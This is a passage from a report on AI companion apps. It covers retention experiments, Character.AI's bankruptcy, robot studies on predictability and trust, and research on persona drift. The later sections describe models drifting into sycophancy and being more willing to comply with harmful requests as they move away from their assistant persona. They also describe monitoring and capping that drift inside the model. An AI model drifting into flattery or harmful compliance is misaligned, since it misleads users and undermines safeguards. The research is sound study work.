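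The paper is also inconsistent about group sizes and dates. In the text, each group has at least 10,000 users and the main results are for day 20, but in the caption of the figure that shows those results, each model has 5,000 users and the results are for day 30. The group size matters when differences are small. If retention is about 7.3%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 1.0 percentage point with 5,000 users in each and 0.7 with 10,000.

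The table that summarises the results has a more serious problem. Lu and colleagues describe each version's advantage over the control group, which used Pygmalion alone, with a straight line:

log(ratio) = a + b × log(k)

The table gives a = 1.7 and b = 2.1 for the mixture's engagement. If the logarithms are natural and time is in days, the right-hand side is about 8.8 on day 30, which would make engagement about 7,000 times as high as in the control group. The numbers must be on some other scale, which the paper does not state.

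The table's retention figures also conflict with the paper's text. According to the paper, Vicuna began with lower retention than the mixture but lost users more slowly, and would catch up after about a year. The figures in the table put the crossing point at log(k) = 1.5, which is day 4 or 5 with natural logarithms and day 32 with base-10 logarithms. The missing scale can't explain the difference, because multiplying all the figures by the same factor would not move that point. It seems safest to rely on the paper's ranking of the models and ignore the sizes of the figures in the table.

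Chai also had an interest in the outcome. Its researchers, some of whom also had university affiliations, ran the experiment, and the finding that its inexpensive models could beat OpenAI's was good publicity. The company released the models, so others can rebuild the mixture, but they would need a large group of users to repeat the test.

Even if variety did cause the improvement, the result might not apply to a long relationship with one companion. The retention tests followed new users for 30 days. These users had no older version of a companion to miss, so the tests could not detect the resentment that long-standing users of Replika and ChatGPT expressed after updates. Irvine and colleagues also note that people in their retention test could talk to as many characters as they liked. A user bored with one character could try another, but someone who has spent six months with Dorota may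 not want to.

### An experiment that would isolate variety

A test of whether variety keeps users coming back has to vary the replies while keeping their quality the same. Raising the sampling temperature for half of the users, the obvious method, would also make the characters less consistent.

One way to test whether variety keeps users coming back is to use the same model and persona file for everyone and sample, say, eight replies to each message. The software would discard any reply that contradicts the persona or scores below a fixed standard. One group of users would then get the reply most similar to what the companion has said before, and another group the least similar, chosen from replies with nearly equal scores. A third group could have a companion whose traits change from month to month, to separate the effect of surface variation from that of character change. The experiment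 should run for at least six months and include people who already have a companion.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in day-30 retention from 7.3% to 8.0%, a firm would need roughly 21,000 people in each group. That is more than the minimum either of Chai's papers reports, but an app with millions of users could easily run a test that size.

### What companies report about retention

Some evidence comes from a different kind of companion, the mobile game Bside, in which players create a character, dress it, give it presents and send it on adventures. In *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed*, Bside's co-founder, Zhu, reports retention of about 60% on day 1 and 25% on day 7 in July 2026. She compares these figures with the analytics firm Adjust's averages for mobile apps of all kinds, about 26% on day 1 and 11–13% on day 7.

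These are a company's figures for its own product, from a month when it was growing quickly in Japan. They are also slightly less impressive than they look. Between day 1 and day 7, Bside's retention falls with an exponent of about −0.45, compared with about −0.4 for the averages. The game keeps a much larger share of its users to day 1 than most apps do, but it then loses them at least as fast.

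Zhu claims that most players come back for something other than conversation. In July, 41% of Bside users never opened its chat function. People who went on an adventure were 5.4 percentage points more likely to return seven days later than people who chatted, and they returned at a higher rate in all 24 daily groups that she examined. Zhu acknowledges that adventures may not cause this difference, since the most committed players are the ones who choose them. She also found a small group of unusually loyal players who only chatted.

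Her explanation fits the preferences of the fiction writers in Andersson and Elmqvist's study. Players write the character's personality, then find out in an adventure how it behaves under pressure. While they are away, the character posts about its day. The surprises come from new events happening to a character the player has defined. But Bside differs from a chat app in so many ways that its retention can't show which of them matters, and players may be returning mainly for the clothes.

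Figures from independent firms mostly cover other products. In *Gen AI Chatbots*, a brief for the analytics firm Apptopia, Blacker (2026) reports 30-day churn, the rate at which users leave, for general assistants. Between June and December 2025, churn fell from 55% to 46% for Claude and rose from 47% to 52% for Perplexity. Blacker attributes Claude's improvement to new features such as better coding, which has little to do with companionship. These percentages also cover all users, while day-30 retention follows only new ones, so subtracting them from 100 does not give a figure comparable to Chai's.

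According to AI Productivity's *AI Apps Convert Better But Lose Users 30% Faster, RevenueCat Data Shows*, AI apps in general turned 8.5% of free trials into paid subscriptions, compared with 5.6% for other apps, but then lost subscribers 30% faster. The figures come from RevenueCat, which provides software for managing app subscriptions. If companion apps follow the same pattern, and they may not, their makers have more trouble keeping customers than winning them. That would be a reason to worry about boredom, though disappointment or a high price could cause the same losses.

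### The size of the market

The market has grown quickly, although estimates of its size are rough. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures that companion apps earned $82 million in the first half of 2025 and had reached 220 million downloads by July. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) puts the category's mobile revenue at $150 million for the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure for the same quarter of 2023.

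These numbers would mean that quarterly revenue more than tripled in about a year, but some of that increase may come from differences in which apps each estimate includes. Comparing revenue with downloads shows how few people pay. Revenue for the first half of 2025 was about 37 cents for every download made up to that July, though many of the people who downloaded an app must have long since stopped using it.

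### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A companion company can have many users and still fail. Character.AI filed in Delaware on October 12, 2026 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said it had "a large and engaged user base", and that its high costs, together with possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, had helped leave it unable to generate enough cash.

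The company's public explanation, in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), was "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes several lawsuits by families who said that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits.

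The company's finances support this. Bot Mutiny cites figures that Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, took from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025, and about $7 million a month from January to August 2026 ($56.1 million in total). Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, which would not have covered even the reduced computing bill, let alone salaries. In August 2026, it was losing $8–9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

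Part of the difficulty is that every message costs the company money. A user who sends twice as many messages requires roughly twice as much computation, but pays the same subscription or, in most cases, none. Character.AI's subscription income peaked at $2.8 million a month. It added advertising in 2025 and in-app purchases in 2026, which tie revenue more closely to use, but not closely enough to cover its costs. Zhu gives the same reason for not building Bside around chat, adding that a post in a character's feed costs a fraction as much as a conversation and stays visible all day. A companion that people return to briefly every day may be worth more to such a firm than one that keeps them talking for hours.

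The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the December sale covers the platform, its models and 21 million user accounts. That is about $1.18 in cash per account. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company values the winning bid, from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, at over $32 million including other consideration, and says that accounts of users under 18 will not be transferred. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. The court is due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8, and PYMNTS reports that 40 state attorneys general have asked it to attach conditions on privacy and safety.

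We can't tell from one bankruptcy whether variety is profitable. Character.AI had spent heavily developing its own models, and a company with lower costs might have survived with the same users. Chai mixed small models to try to lower those costs, and it may have valued the savings as much as the effect on engagement.

Adams wrote that Character.AI had reduced its losses partly by moving to cheaper hardware and by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own. Some of the changes that users noticed in their companions may therefore have resulted more from cost-cutting than from any attempt to make the characters less predictable.

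## What do experiments with robots show about predictability and trust?

People tend to see more of a mind in a machine they cannot predict, but they do not necessarily like it more, and they are often less willing to rely on it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with robots. Chai's tests showed which chatbots people returned to, but not what people thought of them. In a laboratory, researchers can make the same robot more or less predictable, then ask people whether it seems to think, whether they like it and whether they trust it.

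### Why unpredictable machines seem to have minds

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, especially a human mind, to something that isn't human. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, proposed that people do this partly because of effectance motivation, the desire to understand, predict and control their surroundings. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* traces the term to a 1959 paper by the psychologist R. W. White. A machine that behaves unexpectedly frustrates this desire. Most people know far more about other people than about circuits, so a human explanation comes to mind first. For example, describing a faulty printer as stubborn makes its behavior less baffling, even though it doesn't help anyone repair it.

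Waytz and colleagues first asked 112 students about the computers they used most. The more often a computer malfunctioned, the more its owner felt that it had a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52 in one group) or its own beliefs and desires (0.34 in the other). But this could be because people who know little about computers have more trouble with them and also describe them differently, so the researchers then ran experiments.

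In the first experiment, 32 people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read that Clocky would do one or the other, but the owner couldn't choose which. In the second, another 23 people judged similar gadgets while lying in a brain scanner. In the third, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum asked an on-screen version of the robot Asimo ten yes-or-no questions, which it answered at random. The table gives the average ratings of how much of a mind the machines seemed to have.

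| Experiment | Scale | Unpredictable | Predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadget descriptions | 1 to 7 | 2.02 | 1.69 |
| Gadgets, in the scanner | 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| Asimo | 1 to 5 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) |

These averages are all below the midpoint of the scale. Most participants did not believe that an alarm clock could think, and unpredictability only slightly weakened their disbelief.

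The gadget descriptions also varied control along with predictability. The owner of the predictable Clocky could choose what it did, and participants rated the predictable gadgets as much easier to control (5.11 against 2.85 out of 7). The effect may therefore be due to a lack of control as much as to a lack of predictability. With a companion, a user can have some control without being able to predict its behavior. The Reddit user who planned to give a companion random numbers for mood and sleep would have decided that the companion's days should vary, but would not have known what sort of day she was having.

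The robot Asimo's answers had nothing to do with the questions. The unpredictable version said yes five times and no five times, in random order. Of the two predictable versions, one said yes eight times out of ten and the other said no eight times out of ten. If each answer is treated as a separate draw, an even chance of yes or no carries one bit of surprise on average and an 80/20 chance carries 0.72 bits, so by this measure the two predictable versions were equally predictable. But visitors found the mostly-no version considerably more predictable than the mostly-yes version, and only the mostly-no version seemed significantly less human than the random one. Waytz and colleagues suggest that "no" may more often have been the right answer. If so, the visitors were judging whether the answers made sense, which counting yeses and noes does not measure.

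People who say that a gadget has a mind of its own may be speaking figuratively, so the researchers used a brain scanner to test whether they meant it literally. When participants judged the unpredictable gadgets, activity increased in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is also active when people think about other people's minds. This suggests that participants were attributing minds to the gadgets but doesn't prove it, because the region also responds to other things, such as rewards and failed predictions. Its activity rose and fell with that of other areas involved in thinking about minds, which makes the researchers' interpretation more likely.

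The last two experiments tested the effect of wanting to predict behavior. Sixty-three people watched videos of a robot that stopped just before it finished an action. Half were paid a dollar for each correct prediction of what it would do next, and they attributed more of a mind to it than the others did (2.20 against 1.65 out of 7). Both groups saw the robot do the same things, so its behavior can't explain the difference. However, the paid group also rated the robot somewhat higher on qualities such as efficiency, and it wasn't clear from the analysis that the money had raised one kind of rating more than the other. The money may have made people more impressed with the robot in general.

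Finally, 42 people watched videos of a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. They described two of these as if they had human minds and the other two with scientific detachment. They felt they understood and could predict the ones they had humanised better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the experiment measured only this feeling, not whether their predictions were more accurate. Similarly, a user who thinks of Dorota as a moody friend may feel that he knows her well and still be wrong about what she will say tomorrow.

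### Whether people like what they cannot predict

Seeing a mind in a machine did not make people like it. In the first gadget experiment, participants rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive than the predictable ones (2.77 against 3.44 out of 7) and less efficient (3.34 against 4.11). Waytz and colleagues describe this as liking the gadgets less, although they did not ask participants how much they liked them. They asked the museum visitors how much they liked Asimo, and its predictability made no significant difference.

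Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011), in *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior*, got a more favorable result. People who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot attributed more human qualities to it and accepted it more readily. But Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, point out that these participants saw only a picture of a robot with some text. They never had a robot ignore their instructions, so it was easy to accept. Mubin and Bartneck also list this experiment among those that found a preference for predictable robots, which is hard to reconcile with its result.

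### Robots that cheat

A cheating robot is unpredictable in a more purposeful way than one that acts randomly. *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment, published by Short and colleagues in 2010, in which people played rock-paper-scissors against a robot. The robot either played fairly, claimed victory after losing, or changed its hand gesture to win. People talked more to the robot when it cheated, and they were most inclined to treat it as an agent with its own intentions when it changed its gesture.

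In 2015 Litoiu and colleagues had a robot cheat by changing its gesture to win, to lose, or to turn a win or a loss into a tie. People were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it cheated to win than in any other case. Cheating to lose is at least as odd, so unexpectedness alone does not explain the effect. One theory is that humans have evolved to be alert to cheats. Another is that people look for someone to blame when something bad happens to them. It may also be easier to imagine a motive for cheating to win.

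Yasuda and colleagues tested a third theory, that any breach of a social norm makes a robot seem like an agent. Eighty people each played 30 rounds of a game against NAO, a small humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled. Twice mid-game, after losing a round, the robot cheated, swore, insulted the player or, in the control group, announced that it needed to stretch its hand. All three offences provoked stronger emotions than the stretch. Swearing and insults mostly amused people, while cheating drew more anger, confusion and surprise.

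Players with the cheating robot spoke 35.5% of their words in the two special rounds, compared with 15.1% for the insulting robot, 10.1% for the swearing one and 6.5% in the control group. Those rounds made up 6.7% of the game, so the control group's share was about what one would expect if the rounds made no difference. After the game, only players in the cheating group were significantly more likely than the control group to describe the robot as an agent. But with 20 people in each group, the survey found no significant difference between the cheating group and the insulting or swearing groups, so it doesn't show that insults and swearing have no effect.

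These results suggest that people see a mind behind an unexpected act mainly when they can see a motive for it. A user may suspect a fault if Dorota says out of nowhere that she has saved him some gravel, but he may suspect she is a bad loser if she invents an urgent batch of rolls whenever she is losing a word game. Increasing the randomness of her replies would produce more surprises of the first kind than of the second.

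Behaviour that makes a robot seem to have a mind can also make people trust it less. In *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014) showed people videos of the board game Battleship in which one player, either a human or a robot, sometimes cheated by moving a ship out of the line of fire. In the 179 responses they analysed, the robot's score for fairness, honesty and trustworthiness fell from 5.63 out of 7 when it played honestly to 2.36 when it cheated. Its intelligence score rose slightly, from 4.95 to 5.22, while the human player's fell. Ullman and colleagues think people may have considered cheating clever for a robot but stupid for a person.

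### Trusting a robot's competence and trusting its honesty

"Trust" can refer to at least two attitudes. Performance trust is the belief that a machine will do its job competently and consistently, while moral trust is the belief that it is honest and well-intentioned. A user might trust Dorota to send a wake-up message at six but doubt her compliments, or the other way round.

Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, showed 322 people a picture story about a robot on its way to a charging station. Versions of the story differed in whether the robot explained itself, whether its behavior was easy to understand and whether it was predictable. Predictability affected performance trust and people's acceptance of the robot but had no significant effect on moral trust.

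Explanations and ease of understanding affected moral trust in the story about a robot's trip to a charging station, so the questionnaire could detect a difference even though the story gave the robot few chances to act immorally. Perhaps predictability showed no such effect because knowing what a robot will do next tells people whether it works properly, while an explanation also tells them something about whether it is open with them. The effect of predictability may also have been too small for the experiment to detect.

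Explanations also made the robot seem more predictable. They accounted for about 12% of the variation in how predictable people found it, after allowing for the other factors, compared with about 7% for the versions designed to differ in predictability. The gap between these figures could be due to chance, but the effect of explanations was clear. A second experiment, with 901 people and videos of the humanoid robot Pepper, changed all three qualities together, so it can't isolate the effect of predictability.

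### Patience with a disobedient robot

Mubin and Bartneck wanted to see how people behave towards an unpredictable robot when they have to work with it. Participants steered a LEGO robot by voice to a series of colored checkpoints, each of which unlocked a shot at a target. They believed that they were testing the robot's speech recognition, but a hidden operator was pressing the buttons. The researchers recruited 24 people and analysed data from 23, because a battery died during one session. Each person played with one of four types of robot:

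- One obeyed every command.
- One always got a particular command backwards, for example by turning left when told to turn right.
- One got 30% of commands wrong, at random, but immediately apologised and corrected itself.
- One got 30% of commands wrong, at random, and did not correct itself.

People with either of the first two robots finished the game sooner, gave fewer commands and waited longer between them. Mubin and Bartneck interpret the longer waits as patience. Patience may partly explain them, but even a patient driver has to give a new command at once when a robot heads in the wrong direction.

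Their other measure of patience is better. After each round, participants helped to "calibrate" the robot by listening to pairs of tones and saying whether they were the same. The tones always differed, and the task continued until the participant mistakenly said they matched, so it lasted as long as people were willing to pay attention. Those who had played with a predictable robot kept going longer. The paper reports a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large about 5% of the time. The test statistic it gives (F = 4.04) actually corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The two values differ little, and neither is strong evidence.

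The most useful observation is that some participants stopped using the command that one robot always got backwards, much as people do with a dead button on a household appliance. This fits the view of Rabanser and colleagues that expected failures are preferable to rare, unpredictable ones. The unpredictable robots again seemed somewhat more human, although with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Giving the robot a face and arms made no difference to anything the researchers measured.

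All of the surprises in this experiment were errors. Even the robot that corrected itself had first done the wrong thing. None of the robots did anything both unexpected and helpful, such as finding a quicker route to the next checkpoint. The experiment therefore shows that people lose patience with a robot that makes random mistakes, but not how they would respond to one that does something unexpected and helpful.

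### Hidden causes and admitted doubts

A robot can follow a fixed rule and still seem unpredictable if people can't see what it is reacting to. *Data underlying the article* (Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a robot's responses. Some viewers could see what caused the response, while others could not because the researchers had hidden the cause or there was none. Viewers who could not see a cause rated the robot as more unpredictable and less competent, and its perceived unpredictability partly explained the lower competence ratings. Schadenberg and colleagues suggest that a robot should do something extra to make its response understandable when a person may not have noticed what prompted it.

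Companion apps often do things for reasons users can't see. Dorota's question about the user's knee may come from a stored memory, and her message at three in the morning from a timer. If he has forgotten mentioning the knee, the question may seem uncanny or just wrong, even though the software is working as intended. A short preface such as "you told me in March that your knee hurt" would explain the question without making her conversation any duller. This advice extrapolates from videos of a robot, but it would be easy to test.

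A robot can also signal that it is uncertain and ask for help. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed what looked like a delivery robot on a university campus in Sydney, where it stopped in front of a puddle full of leaves. A pair of lenses on top flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the puddle and a message that the robot was unsure about it and needed help. Most helpers told it to go ahead. In interviews afterwards, several people compared the robot to a child or a small dog. Ten said that the encounter made them trust the robot more, six said that their trust had not changed much, and one said that it had fallen.

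Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people passed the robot in 15.5 hours, and somebody helped it on only 29 occasions. Those who stopped were presumably more curious about robots than those who walked on. The supposed delivery was also not for them, so its failure wouldn't have affected them, and a customer waiting for food might have been less charmed by the robot.

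The result also needs caution because some participants trusted the robot more partly for abilities it did not have. They thought that asking for help was intelligent, or that the robot would learn from their answer and manage the next puddle alone. In fact, researchers were driving it by remote control, so it was not learning anything. Admitting uncertainty is also different from behaving unpredictably. The robot stood still and said what it was unsure about, which probably made its next move easier to guess.

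### Does the robot's role decide the effect?

Mubin and Bartneck explain the conflicting results by the robot's role. In their game the robot was a servant, so people wanted it to obey. In earlier work that found people more engaged by an unpredictable robot, the task was competitive, and an opponent who always makes the same move is boring. They add that owners of the robot dog Aibo enjoyed its unpredictable behavior. Waytz and colleagues similarly suggest that people may dislike signs of a mind in a tool with a specific function but like them in something without a specific function, such as a pet or a friend.

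If this is right, experiments with disobedient robots are a poor guide to companions, and firms have good reason to make companions unpredictable. In an interview published by TU Dresden (2025), an expert argues that uncertainty is part of what makes people and animals interesting, and that people eventually tire of a robot whose behavior is entirely pre-programmed. This supports the idea, but it is opinion rather than an experimental result.

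The role explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. The servant, the opponent and the pet differed in role, but also in appearance, behavior and the consequences of their surprises for people. Mubin and Bartneck say they want to vary the role in future work. A proper test would have the same robot do the same unexpected things for people who believed it was their assistant, their opponent or their companion.

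How people react to a robot's unpredictability may depend as much on how it affects them as on the robot's role. The LEGO robot's mistakes slowed its driver down. The robot at the puddle was also supposed to be a servant, but it was somebody else's, and bystanders found its difficulties endearing. On this view, people enjoy unpredictability when it doesn't inconvenience them. Cheating is harder to explain this way, because it made players lose a round and yet they talked to the robot more, though that doesn't necessarily mean they enjoyed its company.

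Many companions also have more than one role. Someone who owns an ElliQ may be delighted by an unexpected joke at breakfast and alarmed by an unexpected change in the time of a medication reminder. If what people want from a robot depends on its role, it must be the role the robot is playing at that moment, not the category in which a firm sells it. The same robot could then be surprising in conversation but would have to be predictable when handling medication.

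### How far the results apply to chatbots

Several of these experiments were very small. Mubin and Bartneck compared 12 people who had predictable robots with 11 who had unpredictable ones. With groups that small, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations or more, which is very large for psychology. Small experiments that find a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate it. Waytz and colleagues also had small groups, but they found the same pattern in several experiments, which makes their main conclusion more convincing than any single result.

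Researchers also measure different things when they study anthropomorphism. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites a review that found seven definitions of the term in 57 studies from 2000 to 2020. Waytz and colleagues asked about consciousness and free will, while Yasuda and colleagues counted words and analysed how people described the robot. Someone may chat to a cheating robot without believing it is conscious, so agreement between these studies is less informative than it looks.

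The encounters were also short. People answered questions about a picture or a video, or played for a few minutes with a robot they had never seen before. Waytz and colleagues quote the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who wrote in 1950 that the urge to master something new disappears as it becomes familiar. If he was right, unpredictability may make a companion seem alive in the first week but have much less effect after six months. A companion that keeps changing, however, may never become familiar enough for the effect to fade. A ten-minute experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

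A random yes or no can add to the impression that Asimo has a mind because little else suggests one. Dorota, as a chatbot, already talks fluently about her brother and her bread, so another surprise may add very little. Her mistakes are also harder to recognise. Everyone can see the error when a robot turns left after being told to turn right, but an odd reply from Dorota could be a joke, a mood or a lapse of memory. Her user may well choose the most human explanation, and he will then be slower to notice when something has gone wrong.

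## How stable is a companion's personality over long use?

Most tests find that assigned personas tend to fade over long conversations and that AI companions are often bad at recalling how the user has been, although nearly all of these tests use simulated users. The tests also suggest that much of the change in personality is accidental, even when it looks like a deepening relationship.

### The ANCHOR audit

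In July 2026, Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues published an unusually direct test of personality stability in *Best Friends, Not Forever*. Their audit, ANCHOR, covers 2,008 generated conversations and 27 companion personas. It varies how often the user and companion talk (nine schedules), how the companion stores memories (three settings) and which language model it runs on (four models).

ANCHOR uses one kind of probe to check whether the companion still acts like its persona, and another to check whether it can recall its history with the user. For Dorota, a persona probe might be a complaint about a parking fine, which she should answer bluntly rather than sympathetically. A history probe might ask which one of these describes the user lately: nervous about an operation, pleased about a job, angry with his sister, or homesick.

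*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average trajectory accuracy of 44.4%, which scores a companion over the course of a relationship and not on a single reply. Recall of the user's state was near chance in every memory setting, and chance is 25% with four options. A companion that knew the answer one time in five and guessed otherwise would score 40% (20% + 80%/4), so a score near 25% means that the companion almost never knew the answer.

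The 44.4% is harder to interpret than the recall failure, because it averages over personas, schedules and models that may have performed very differently. Recall failed in all three memory settings, so none of the storage methods ANCHOR tested was enough to fix it.

### Describing a character and acting like one

The companions' answers to personality questionnaires did not match how they behaved turn by turn. The most likely reason is that describing a character is easier than playing it. Dorota's persona file calls her blunt, so a model can answer a question about whether she is blunt by finding the word in the file. Producing a blunt reply is harder when a user has just written three paragraphs about a terrible day, because the recent conversation favours a soft one. Behnam and colleagues criticise benchmarks with written personas on similar grounds, because a system can answer questions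 about the persona by reading its description.

*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) proposes a way to measure how closely a persona's description of itself matches its behavior. The persona answers an 18-item questionnaire about six facets of personality five times, with the items in a different order each time, and the median answers become its self-description. It then chooses between actions in various scenarios and writes free answers to 18 prompts. Another model scores the written answers from 1 to 5. The paper measures consistency as the correlation between the self-description and the behavior.

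This would catch a companion that describes itself as blunt and behaves sweetly, but it could miss other changes because correlation compares the shape of two profiles, not their level. If Dorota scored one point lower in her behavior than in her self-portrait on all six facets, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. With only six facets, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

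### What real conversations add

Simulated conversations can't show how often a companion's failures matter to a real user, because researchers write them around the memory they want to test, so nearly every message gives the companion a chance to forget something. Behnam and colleagues collected 27,218 messages from ten real relationships on a companion app, each lasting up to 120 days, with the users' consent. In a random sample of the users' messages, only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread. For those that did, the oldest message they depended on was a median of 2,157 messages back. Someone who sends 60 messages a day would therefore give a companion about two chances a day to forget something, often from weeks ago.

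In the real conversations, models also made the opposite mistake of bringing up the past for no reason. Models that saw no earlier messages never did this. When the researchers supplied ten earlier messages regardless of relevance, the models referred to the past in 60.8% of the cases where nothing called for it. Labelling the same messages "retrieved memories" instead of "earlier turns from this chat" made models 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to use them, so a heading that the user never sees can make a companion seem more preoccupied with the past.

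Two of the ten relationships in these data supply 73% of the messages. A model also reworded every message to protect the users' privacy, which makes it hard to study changes in a companion's manner. More importantly, Behnam and colleagues tested what AI systems understood about the user, not whether the companion stayed in character. ANCHOR tests character but has no real users, so how fast personas drift in real relationships is still unknown.

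### Why personas drift

In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with assigned personas talk to each other. They found that popular models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from their personas within eight rounds. They attributed this partly to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token has when the model computes the next one.

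Attention weights come from the same exponential formula that turns word scores into probabilities. They add up to one, so every new message reduces the persona file's share. Suppose Dorota's file is 300 tokens long and each of its tokens scores 3 points higher than a token of conversation. The file gets 95% of the weight when the conversation is also 300 tokens long, but only 17% when the conversation reaches 29,700 tokens. Real models run many such calculations at once and can learn to favor the persona more strongly, but the dilution works the same way.

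Dilution does not appear to explain all of the drift, since pasting the persona back into the conversation only partly prevents it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found that in simulated conversations, repeating the full persona or adding a reflective reminder slowed the decline by only 22–38%. Even when the software repeated the persona three times, the average behavior score fell from 26.3 to 13.2. An instruction about the particular behavior that had slipped, which the software added only when drift crossed a threshold, slowed the decline by 87%.

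One possible reason a companion's personality drifts is that a long conversation is full of its own replies, and a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given. If Dorota's character file describes her as blunt but she has gushed for fifty messages, those messages are strong evidence that she gushes and can outweigh the description. An instruction to stop agreeing with everything the user says is harder to misread than the word "blunt".

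Reminders can also work for reasons unrelated to the persona. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, a short reminder that included the model's identity and an example of the required format improved compliance with other strict formats by 8.1 percentage points. A placebo with the same structure but no persona content improved compliance just as much.

A companion's stability also depends on the kind of conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), by Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, tested seven models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all deteriorated, more so when the dialogue had a practical goal than when it centred on the persona. Dorota would probably drift further out of character while helping with a tax return than while talking about her brother.

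A companion's personality also shifts towards the user's. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* describes 2,940 simulated conversations between Google's model Gemma 2 27B and users with contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic. The model mirrored these styles without being told to. The researchers measured effects of at least 3.4 standard deviations in the model's internal activity. If measurements from the two groups of conversations each follow a bell curve, a difference that size leaves an overlap of only about 9%. The difference in the replies may be much less obvious.

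Memory adds its own errors. When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to shorten it, and each new summary may lose or distort something. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each rewriting, it has only a 21% chance of surviving thirty. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), which followed people using a companion over time, describes a participant whose companion remembered occasional activities as regular habits. When another participant corrected a mistake, the companion understood at once, but "later it would forget again". *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) warns that stale memories can also make a persona more consistent but less able to change.

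Sometimes the persona file goes missing altogether. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines an agent that lost its system-level persona but kept the conversation in which it had used that persona. The agent gave a reply that flatly contradicted the persona, then seemed to return to normal. But a model can copy a character's manner from the transcript without having the character's instructions, so a few normal replies don't prove that the fault is gone.

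An unannounced model update can coincide with any of these, so when a user notices that Dorota has become kinder, the change may have several causes.

### Personality as a direction inside the model

Researchers can also look for drift inside the model. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and some personality traits correspond roughly to directions in that space. *Persona Vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in 2025, finds the direction for a trait such as sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) by comparing activations when the model shows the trait with activations when it doesn't. A developer can then use the direction to monitor the trait, or strengthen or weaken the trait by adding the direction to the activations or subtracting it from them.

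Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied this approach to whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful Assistant that companies train models to be by default. The Assistant Axis is a direction, v, that captures this difference:

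v = (average activations as the Assistant) − (average activations in other roles)

The researchers measure drift by averaging the activations over a reply and calculating how far that average, h, extends along the axis, v, using the dot product ⟨h, v⟩. A falling value means the model is moving away from the Assistant.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing. They moved away when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. This suggests that the models were mostly reacting to the latest message rather than drifting gradually. In one conversation, a series of practical questions brought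 the model back towards the Assistant.

This result fits the one in *Persistent Personas?*, although the drift there went the opposite way. A companion has to handle both practical tasks, which pull a character towards the default Assistant, and emotional conversation, which pulls the Assistant away from its default.

Distance from the Assistant also correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model complied with a harmful request on the next turn. The character mattered too, because the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both are about equally far from the Assistant.

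Lu, Gallagher and colleagues then limited the drift with a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

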